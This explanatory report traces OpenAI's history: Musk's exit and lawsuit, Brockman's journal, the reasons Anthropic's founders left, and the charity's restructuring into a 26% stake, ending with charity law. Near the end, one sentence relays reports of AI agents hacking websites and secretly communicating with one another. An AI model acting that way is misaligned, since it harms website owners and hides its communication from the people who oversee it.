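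Late that night Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, emailed Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and that Google's parent company could easily afford it. Karpathy thought OpenAI's most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". (The judge's order attributes the phrase to Musk, but he was forwarding Karpathy's email.) Musk called it "exactly right", but thought that even with Tesla's money "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small".

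The others still refused, and Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, planning to build another rival to Google. OpenAI says he told the staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the billions they hoped to raise, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla.

### Brockman's private journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal during the lawsuit, and Fortune (2026) called it the most damaging piece of evidence for the claim that Musk had been lied to. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

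Brockman put his name to the email warning about dictatorship in the same month. He and Sutskever admitted in it that hopes of money had made them too ready to accept Musk's control, but in his private journal Brockman also counted money among the reasons to refuse it. This complicates the warning but doesn't make it insincere.

The long entry for 6 November mattered most at trial. Brockman concluded after breakfast with Sutskever that "we truly want the b-corp", their loose name for a public benefit corporation. Then he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

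Musk's lawyers read this as a confession. One of them, Marc Toberoff, said there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI had told the court there was no evidence that anyone misled Musk in 2017. The judge disagreed, writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage she had to view the evidence in Musk's favour, so she decided only that a jury should hear it.

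OpenAI responded by publishing much more of the entry. Straight after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted what they should tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI says the question that day was whether to accept Musk's October terms, and that Brockman was declining to make a promise he might break. OpenAI's reading of this line is more convincing, since someone who writes that he cannot say something because it would turn out to be a lie appears to be deciding not to say it. OpenAI also points to passages that Musk's lawyers left out, including one in which Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

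In a later line, Brockman foresaw "a very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He conceded that Musk would be right to say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they had still wanted to go ahead without him. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a company. But Brockman was writing about a company without Musk, and OpenAI now acknowledges that it "privately considered removing Elon from our board" that November. Musk therefore had some reason to feel deceived about his own place in the plan, even if he knew it involved a company. It is less clear how much this cost him as a donor, since he had already given most of his money by then.

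After meeting Musk, Brockman added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In cross-examination, Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, cited such passages alongside Brockman's fortune of about $30 billion, Local News Matters reported. Musk testified that he thought he had started a non-profit and the others stole it (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). OpenAI's defence is that Musk left by choice and that it never pushed him out. A charity has no owner, so if the conversion took anything wrongly, it took it from the public, although both Musk and Brockman treated the charity as something that could be stolen from Musk.

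### What Musk had agreed to

OpenAI says Musk accepted a for-profit company and objected only when he could not control it. The documents support the first claim. In notes of a September 2017 call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". His lawyers quoted the words about philanthropy to the court but left out those about the transition. After the call, Musk had a company registered, and in December 2018 he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", far more than donors had ever given it.

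OpenAI overstates its case, though, when it calls what Musk accepted "the exact structure OpenAI has today". He said in the call that the non-profit "should still exist in some form", which leaves open whether it would control the company or own any of it.

Musk says he considered a company that would support the charity's mission, and that after the talks collapsed the others assured him OpenAI would stay a non-profit. His email of 20 September fits this account, since it gave them a choice between leaving to start something of their own and continuing the charity. Moving the charity's work into a company without him was not one of the options.

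Musk had warning of the company that OpenAI created in 2019. Altman sent him its draft terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement the following March. Musk replied to neither, and after the press reported the news, he asked Altman only to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap on investors' profits was, or that nearly all the charity's intellectual property was moving to the company. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether he had been deceived, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

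## Why did the founders of Anthropic leave OpenAI?

Dario Amodei gave his plainest answer in June 2026, when he said he had stopped trusting the people who ran OpenAI. The evidence mostly supports him, but it also shows a long fight over credit and power that he leaves out. The people who left had led the work on OpenAI's most powerful models, which makes it harder to defend the popular account that a cautious group left a reckless one.

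In 2026, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote the fullest account of the break, which To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but named none of these sources. Nearly all the private scenes in it therefore come from unnamed people, some of whom may own shares in one of the companies.

Few documents from the time are public. Hagey and Jin quote an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in 2019 and describe a memo that Amodei wrote as he left. OpenAI's announcement of his departure and some lines from his private notes are also public. Amodei has given his side in interviews, and Sutskever has testified under oath about part of the quarrel.

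### Layoffs and a plan to sell AGI

In early 2016 Amodei worked at Google and shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everybody's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it unwise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this disagreement as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and placed himself on the side of openness.

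Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what every employee had contributed, and six to twelve of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. One of them later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

That autumn an adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on ethics and policy. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate, first with one another and eventually with the US government, and so bring about something like an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw a way for OpenAI to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, reasoning that selling to all of them would not destabilise the world order. These powers included Russia and China, and Amodei thought selling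 to them was close to treason. He considered resigning.

Brockman's idea was consistent with his hope in 2016 for a balance of power between AIs. If such a balance is the best protection, it might make sense to supply all the great powers at once. Amodei evidently thought some buyers were too dangerous to include in any balance. So the two men disagreed about safety, even though the subject came up as a fundraising idea. But OpenAI's staff discussed the plan only briefly, and only unnamed sources report what Brockman said, so the episode is weak evidence of what he would have done.

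### Altman's promises and the language-model project

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman took over the leadership. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman did. Then, at a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

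Altman could keep both promises literally, because people with the right to dismiss the boss do not necessarily run the company. But Amodei had asked for an assurance about power, and Altman had given the other two considerable power without telling Amodei.

The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, the models that later powered ChatGPT. Brockman wanted to join the work, but Amodei, then research director, did not want him involved at all. Daniela, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, led the project with Radford and told Brockman he could not work on it. When Altman asked her to reconsider, she offered to step down instead, and he asked her to stay.

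At a staff meeting Amodei then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman off the project, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences had been used in a quarrel between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. The executives were fighting over who would work on the laboratory's most promising project, and nothing in Hagey and Jin's account of the episode concerns safety.

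### From promotion to peer reviews

Amodei also felt that he did not get enough credit. He told people that Altman played down his role, and it annoyed him that Brockman discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama, and he was angry that nobody had told him.

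The following year Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 he told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had promised not to disparage colleagues' projects that he didn't believe in. The email is the best evidence that credit mattered, because it was written at the time and includes publicity among the terms. But it is Altman's version of the deal, written for the board that supervised him.

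A few months later Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. They denied it. Altman said another senior executive had told him this, so Daniela called her into the room, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

If this account is accurate, Altman denied his words to the people who had just heard him say them. Hagey and Jin place only four people in the room and do not say whether any of them was a source. Altman did have some reason to worry about a private channel to the board, because Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, sat on it.

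By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela at length of abusing her power by inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read his review before she did and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw it.

### The exit and the leaving memo

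In late 2020 a group formed around Amodei to start a company, and Daniela led the exit negotiations with their lawyers. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei answered that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into market companies and public-good companies. Market companies expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI, and he counted OpenAI among them. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities that AGI brought. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

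Hagey and Jin do not report whether the percentages measured money, staff or priority. If he meant money, a laboratory with $100 million to spend would put $75 million into research for the public and $25 million into products, however much it could earn by reversing the figures. In their summary, he gave no rule for keeping this split once the products became very profitable.

A charity controlled OpenAI at the time and investors' returns were capped, but Amodei still called it a market company. He evidently judged a developer by how it spent its effort, and Anthropic itself was a company from the start. He also reserved a quarter of his ideal company for the market, so he wasn't proposing to give up selling AI.

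OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction together with Sutskever. It said he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship, and Amodei had told the staff, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." Neither man hinted at the shouting. Within weeks the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had left.

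### Safety and the Microsoft deal

Amodei has said that OpenAI's leaders did not mean what they said about safety, but he has never said that a single safety decision drove him out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said his group did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was "taking these things seriously". The Decoder reports that he led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the decisions about governance, safety research and when to release models.

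OpenAI had a different theory of how to make AI safe. Mira Murati, who took on new responsibilities for research, products and partnerships when Amodei left, said in the announcement of his departure that OpenAI would learn to deploy AI safely by using its models carefully in products. This is reasonable, since users find faults that a laboratory misses. But products also bring deadlines and customers, and someone who wanted three quarters of the effort to go to the public good would expect them to crowd out slower research. Altman said in the same announcement that OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger". He was less emphatic in 2026, when he told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. He promised only "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

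According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denied in November 2024 that he left because of Microsoft's 2019 investment or because OpenAI had begun to sell its models, although many people believe he left for one of these reasons. He pointed out that he had built GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it. The dates support his account, since he accepted a promotion a few months after the Microsoft deal and stayed for another year.

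Amodei's private notes complicate the denial. The *New Yorker* obtained more than 200 pages of them, and Tech Brew summarised the magazine's findings. Amodei had pressed for the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI. Keeping that promise was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival.

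That veto made OpenAI's most unusual safety promise nearly worthless, because OpenAI could have kept it only if its largest investor agreed to let it give up the race. Amodei told Fridman that there had been "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal", which fits the notes. The deal probably contributed to the break by damaging his trust, though he did not object to taking Microsoft's money. The notes were written at the time, but by only one party to the quarrel, and the published extracts are short.

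### The people who left had scaled GPT-3

Scaling means making an AI model more capable by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Amodei and his colleagues found that performance improved in a regular pattern as these increased, and they called such patterns scaling laws. In February 2026 he said that he and his co-founders had been convinced of two things: that scaling would work, and that models this powerful had to be built "in the right way". He felt he was not convincing OpenAI's leadership of the second. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had also believed in scaling, Amodei answered, "we succeeded", according to The Singju Post (2026).

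Critics who want AI development to slow down argue that people who feared a race, as Amodei did, should not have built the models that started it. Much of their evidence comes from Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number for one project. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. He and several future co-founders of Anthropic also published the scaling laws in January 2020, which showed competitors what to try.

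By Hao's account, Amodei had two safety reasons for this. He had been testing ways to train AI on people's preferences, and he needed a language model good enough to discuss human values with. He also argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but hold back the release, so it would have time to make the model safe before others caught up.

This repeats the counterweight argument, but competitors did not give OpenAI time for safety work. DeepMind put more resources into large language models after GPT-3 appeared. Google's leaders resisted large-scale training until ChatGPT came out, which suggests that it was less inevitable than Amodei's circle assumed. If no other company was about to spend that much, OpenAI was shortening the time available for safety work. But nobody can say by how much, because researchers elsewhere at Google were also asking for more computers.

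The plan to build first and release later also required Amodei to trust whoever would decide on the release, since he did not make that decision himself. Once he doubted Altman, he could no longer use the plan to defend scaling at OpenAI, which makes his reasons for leaving more coherent than the critics allow. It does not excuse the timing. According to Hagey and Jin, he had caught Altman making conflicting promises in 2018, and his notes record the discovery of Microsoft's veto in 2019. Yet he spent part of 2020 finishing the most powerful language model in the world for the same people.

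### Credit and power

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* relays Hagey's view that plenty of evidence supports the safety explanation, while noting that personal slights and power struggles played a part. The episodes that Hagey and Jin describe give the safety explanation less support than that. Only the argument about telling the public, the plan to sell AGI and the leaving memo are clearly about how to handle dangerous technology. The others concern jobs, access, publicity and who had said what about whom. But their sources may remember personal fights better than policy discussions, and reporters prefer scenes that nobody has published.

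In a deposition on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, who had led research with Amodei, about these struggles. In a 2023 memo, Sutskever had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. His overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he said he did not know exactly what they were.

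He is the only named witness on this point, and he had a stake in it, because he would have lost authority if Amodei had run research. But his testimony agrees with the unnamed sources, who say Amodei insisted in 2018 that Brockman and Sutskever not be in charge and refused in 2020 to work with Brockman. Brockman's complaint that Daniela used procedure to get her way is further evidence that the Amodeis wanted more control over OpenAI than Altman would give them.

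Amodei might have asked to report to the board because he wanted the chief executive's power, or because he feared that the chief executive was breaking safety promises. The board also included his brother-in-law. His motive matters less than it seems, because whoever held power at OpenAI made the safety decisions. The quarrels over Obama and the podcast were different because they concerned publicity, and losing them would not have made any model more dangerous.

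### Trust in Altman

Amodei's public explanation became harsher over time. In December 2020 he thanked Altman and spoke of a shared goal. Fortune (2023) attributed his departure to a wish to build a more trusted model. In 2024 he told Fridman that people should stop arguing with someone else's vision and go off with people they trust. He asked how safety could be more than something a company talks about because it helps with recruiting, but he called "who trusts who" part of a "profoundly uninteresting" drama.

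By June 2026, Dario Amodei's account of leaving OpenAI centred on honesty. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that there had been valid disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that people were not honest and that their values were not what they claimed. Business Today nevertheless reported the interview as an account of concerns about safety and governance.

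Amodei had commercial reasons to speak up by then. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's staff talked of presenting their company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei also told Chang that business customers care a lot about trust. Earlier in the year, he had called OpenAI "mendacious" in an internal message after it made a deal with the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic. Hagey and Jin report that he had also compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

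Amodei did not invent his distrust of Altman for the share sale. While still at OpenAI, he wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew, quoting the *New Yorker*. In a 2023 memo to the directors who soon afterwards dismissed Altman, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever had no wish to flatter Amodei, and had once benefited from one of Altman's conflicting promises. He relied on Murati's account for much of the memo, and said in 2025 that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Even so, his agreement with Amodei is the best support for the view that Altman's conduct, and not just Amodei's pride, caused the break.

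Amodei does not distrust every competitor. He told Chang that he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that their companies swapped safety ideas "all the time". In 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had feared a dictatorship under Hassabis. Amodei also told Chang that some of the people building AI were much more trustworthy than others. He wants the trustworthy ones to adopt good standards together, so that the rest have to follow.

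Anyone who founds a rival because they distrust the leading developer needs to be a good judge of character. OpenAI's founders and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached opposite conclusions about whether to trust Hassabis. Amodei probably knows him better than Musk's circle did, but he also has more to lose by criticising him, because Google, Hassabis's employer, owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power.

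## How did OpenAI's charity come to hold a quarter of a company?

When Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, the company he worked for was less than two years old. The charity had moved its researchers into the company in 2019, kept control of it and capped what investors could earn. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to remove both the cap and the charity's control. They removed the cap, but public campaigns and two attorneys general made them leave the charity formally in control. The charity received 26% of the company in exchange for its old claim on profits above the cap.

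### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI announced the company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money but have little say. The charity owned the general partner, so the charity's board controlled the company. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter came before their returns, even if they lost everything. Only a minority of the charity's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

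The new company started with about 100 workers and received nearly all the charity's intellectual property. The charity kept some educational programmes and policy work. From then on, its most valuable possessions were the right to choose who ran the company and the right to receive any profit left after everyone else had reached their ceiling.

OpenAI set that ceiling at 100 times the investment for the first investors and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion, and the other $2 billion would go to the charity. Very few investments return 100 times the money, so the ceiling would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought AGI might make possible. If OpenAI had been very successful but fallen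 short of that, the investors would have taken nearly all the profits.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, added an undisclosed sum in 2021 and agreed in January 2023 to invest a further sum, which the press put at $10 billion. While the deal was still being worked out that month, Semafor reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would receive 49%, other investors and employees 49%, and the charity 2%, until the ceilings took effect. The Decoder also gave 49% as the share of profits that Microsoft reportedly claimed before the recapitalization.

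On these terms, the charity would have waited a long time for its money. If OpenAI had made $100 billion of profit after Microsoft invested $13 billion, Microsoft would have recovered its investment from the first $17.3 billion, with the other $4.3 billion presumably going to earlier investors and staff. The charity would then have received 2% of the remaining $82.7 billion, or about $1.7 billion. Its share would have risen from 2% to 100% only after Microsoft and the others had reached their ceilings.

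*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also agreed to let the ceilings rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a ceiling doubles about every four years, so a company that took decades to become enormously profitable might never have reached it.

In this period the charity had nearly all the control but the last claim on profits, after investors and employees. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto mergers with a safety-minded rival, a power that had greatly troubled Amodei. In November 2023 the charity's directors used their power over the chief executive to dismiss Altman, though the dismissal lasted only a few days.

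### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The charity would have received some of those shares, with the number based on a valuation by independent financial advisers. This large investment would have made the charity very rich, but it would no longer have controlled the company. The corporation would have run OpenAI's business, and the charity would have hired its own staff to work on health care, education and science.

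OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. It pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that other companies were putting into AI, and said investors willing to provide such sums wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission, and made it hard for the charity to do much beyond controlling the company.

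OpenAI had designed the 2019 structure to make directors put the mission before investors, so the complaint about the board is strange. The charity's stated mission concerns AGI, and its control of OpenAI gave it an unusually direct way to pursue that mission. It is therefore hard to defend the premise of the complaint about the charity, which is that grants for medicine and schools would serve its purpose better than deciding how OpenAI builds AGI.

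The financial reason was much better supported. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that reportedly let them ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of that year. These investors wanted ordinary shares, but OpenAI's leaders had accepted both deadlines and so had created some of the urgency themselves.

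Later fundraising also shows that the plan combined two changes that OpenAI could have made separately. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, of which Amazon provided $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. All of it went into a company whose board the charity still appointed. The investors evidently wanted the ceilings gone, but they did not need the charity to give up its control as well. (They might have objected more if they had expected the charity to use that control against them.)

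### The campaigns and the reversal of May 2025

Two groups of critics with different aims opposed the plan in early 2025. Dozens of Californian charities and labour organisations asked Bonta, the state's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets and put them in the hands of people independent of OpenAI. They worried mainly about wealth that belonged to the public, and their demands were compatible with the charity giving up control, as long as it received full value and had its own board.

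Former employees and scholars wanted the charity to keep control. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court in Musk's case to hear their view that the charity's control was essential to the mission. They said OpenAI's leaders had used the structure to recruit staff who cared about safety. Later that month former employees, law professors and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, sent both attorneys general the open letter *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the charity existed to make sure AGI was developed for everyone's benefit, which it could do by supervising the developer. They said a fund for good causes, however large, could not replace that supervision.

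The former employees' argument is more damaging to the December plan. If the charity's purpose required it to control OpenAI, then OpenAI could not have fixed the plan by offering the charity more shares in return for control.

Neither group could stop the plan by itself. The attorneys general could have sued, and OpenAI had been talking to both offices for months. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two offices. Outsiders cannot tell how much the civic leaders and the officials each mattered. The officials' power to sue was probably decisive, although the campaigners supplied legal arguments and made it harder for the officials to approve the plan quietly.

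OpenAI still planned to turn the company into a public benefit corporation and remove the ceilings. Altman told employees, "This is not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler," according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. He said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might one day need trillions.

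In the same letter, Altman gave a reason for dropping the ceilings that was unrelated to fundraising. He wrote that they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI developer might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015 that Google would be that dominant developer, and the ceilings were a promise about what would happen if OpenAI dominated instead. If Altman was right that no company would dominate, few investors would ever reach their ceiling, and keeping it would cost them little. Investors who insisted on removing the ceilings presumably saw some chance of profits large enough to exceed them.

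### The recapitalization of 28 October 2025

Before the exchange could happen, OpenAI had to agree terms with Microsoft, which would have to give up its old claim on profits. They reached a non-binding agreement in September 2025. OpenAI then said the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion, which was over 20% of the company at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used the following month. On 28 October, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the recapitalization was complete and that the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion.

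The exchange replaced ranked claims on profits with a single kind of share. Microsoft gave up its right to about half the profits up to a ceiling and received roughly 27% of the company, with no ceiling on its returns. Employees and other investors received 47% between them. The Foundation gave up its right to everything above the ceilings and received 26%, along with the warrant. According to OpenAI, the Foundation's directors were advised by independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

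Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the restructure gave every holder ordinary equity. If OpenAI Group paid out $100 billion in dividends, the Foundation would receive $26 billion under the October 2025 holdings, compared with about $1.7 billion under the payment order reported in 2023. But if the company paid out many trillions, the old arrangement could have given the Foundation far more.

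Taylor presented the change as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is a fair description, because under the old structure most of the charity's money would have come after OpenAI had made its fortune. He said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and technical protections against AI's risks, but he gave no deadline for spending it. The Foundation's shares can fund grants on that scale only if somebody buys them or the company pays large dividends.

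Microsoft has more than its 27% stake. The October agreement gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. Microsoft also receives part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI pays this whether or not it makes a profit, so Microsoft collects it before any shareholder, including the Foundation, receives a dividend. By 2026 the two companies had agreed to limit these payments to $38 billion, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). PitchBook expected OpenAI to reach the limit around 2028 and thought that without the limit OpenAI could not cover its costs in time.

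The attorneys general attached conditions to their approval, most of them about safety and the board. The table shows how control and the claim on profits changed at each step, including the plan that OpenAI abandoned.

| | 2015 | 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the research | The charity | The capped-profit company | A public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation |
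| Who controls it | The charity's board | The charity's board, through the general partner | The corporation's own board | The Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's board |
| Who may receive profits | Nobody | Investors and employees up to their ceilings, then the charity | All shareholders, with no ceiling | All shareholders, with no ceiling |
| What the charity is entitled to | Any surplus, for use on its purpose | Everything above the ceilings, and reportedly 2% before that | Shares, in a number still to be decided | 26% of the shares, and a warrant |

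### What is left of the 26%

The Foundation probably no longer holds a quarter of the company, because OpenAI Group has issued many new shares since October 2025. Newspapers still quote the old figure of 26% because OpenAI has since given the stake's value in dollars. For example, the *New York Times* repeated the figure in December 2026, in a passage Slashdot quotes from its report on the Foundation's tax filing.

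One can estimate the Foundation's current share from OpenAI's fundraising. In February 2026 investors agreed to put $110 billion into the company, valuing it at $730 billion before the investment and $840 billion after. OpenAI said this raised the value of the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion, which is at least 21.4% of $840 billion. The fall from 26% is about what one would expect, since the round would have reduced a stake of exactly 26% to 22.6% if the Foundation bought no new shares.

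By March the round had grown to $122 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It valued the company at $852 billion and lowered the two estimates of the Foundation's stake to about 21% and 22%. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and hoped to raise up to $9 billion more. Even the full $20 billion would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point.

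So the Foundation now holds about 21% or 22% of OpenAI Group, assuming that the $180 billion excludes the warrant and that OpenAI has not diluted the Foundation's stake by giving employees many new shares. A list of shareholders that circulated in 2026 credits the Foundation with 2.6 billion shares and Altman with none, but the list is labelled "estimated/reconstructed", as The VC Corner reports.

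At the November valuation, the Foundation's 21% of the company is worth about $260 billion, twice what its shares were worth when the recapitalization closed. The Foundation has kept its control even as its percentage has fallen, because that control rests on its Class N shares. But each new funding round reduces the charity's share of any future profit.

### The delayed stock-market listing

The recapitalization also made it practical for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, because claims with a different cap on returns for each investor would have been hard to trade. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for a listing, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself* reported. A confidential filing lets a company show its draft documents to the regulator before publishing them, and does not oblige it to list.

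OpenAI has since put off the listing. Altman said on 11 September that it would not happen in 2026, because recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment". In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) links the remark to incidents in which AI agents had hacked websites and secretly communicated with one another. Altman also used the delay to defend OpenAI's structure. He said the company had put up with the structure's complications for years so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

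Safety may have been one reason for the delay, but it was not the first. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list its shares. A leading consideration then was Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its listing and quickly fallen. Shareholders might have wanted the delay anyway, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would act against their interests.

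OpenAI's finances have since given it another reason to wait. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own targets. OpenAI was struggling to fill its $20 billion round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, but a person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can probably afford to wait a year or two. However, it had also committed to spending more than $665 billion on chips and data centres.

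As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. If it raises money by issuing new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake will fall from about 21% to 20%. A listing would also give the Foundation a market where it could sell shares to pay for its promised grants, but each sale would reduce its portion of OpenAI's later profits.

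## What does the law require when a charity's work moves into a business?

OpenAI's charity has twice exchanged something valuable for a claim on a company. In 2019 it gave up its technology, and in 2025 it gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Charity law permits such exchanges as long as the charity gets fair value, its insiders do not enrich themselves, and whatever it receives continues to serve its purpose.

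### The rules

Two states supervise OpenAI's charity. Delaware law sets its directors' duties, while California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI declined to argue about how far California's power reached. Five months later, it signed an agreement with the California attorney general that identifies its charity as one subject to that power.

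In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's leading case on charity directors, several members of the Kirby family accused a relative of illegally removing them as directors of a foundation and using it to advance his own business interests. The Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", a passage quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). The directors of a steel company may switch to selling insurance if it pays better, but a charity's directors do not have that freedom. Their approval also does not make a transaction binding if the transaction clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets.

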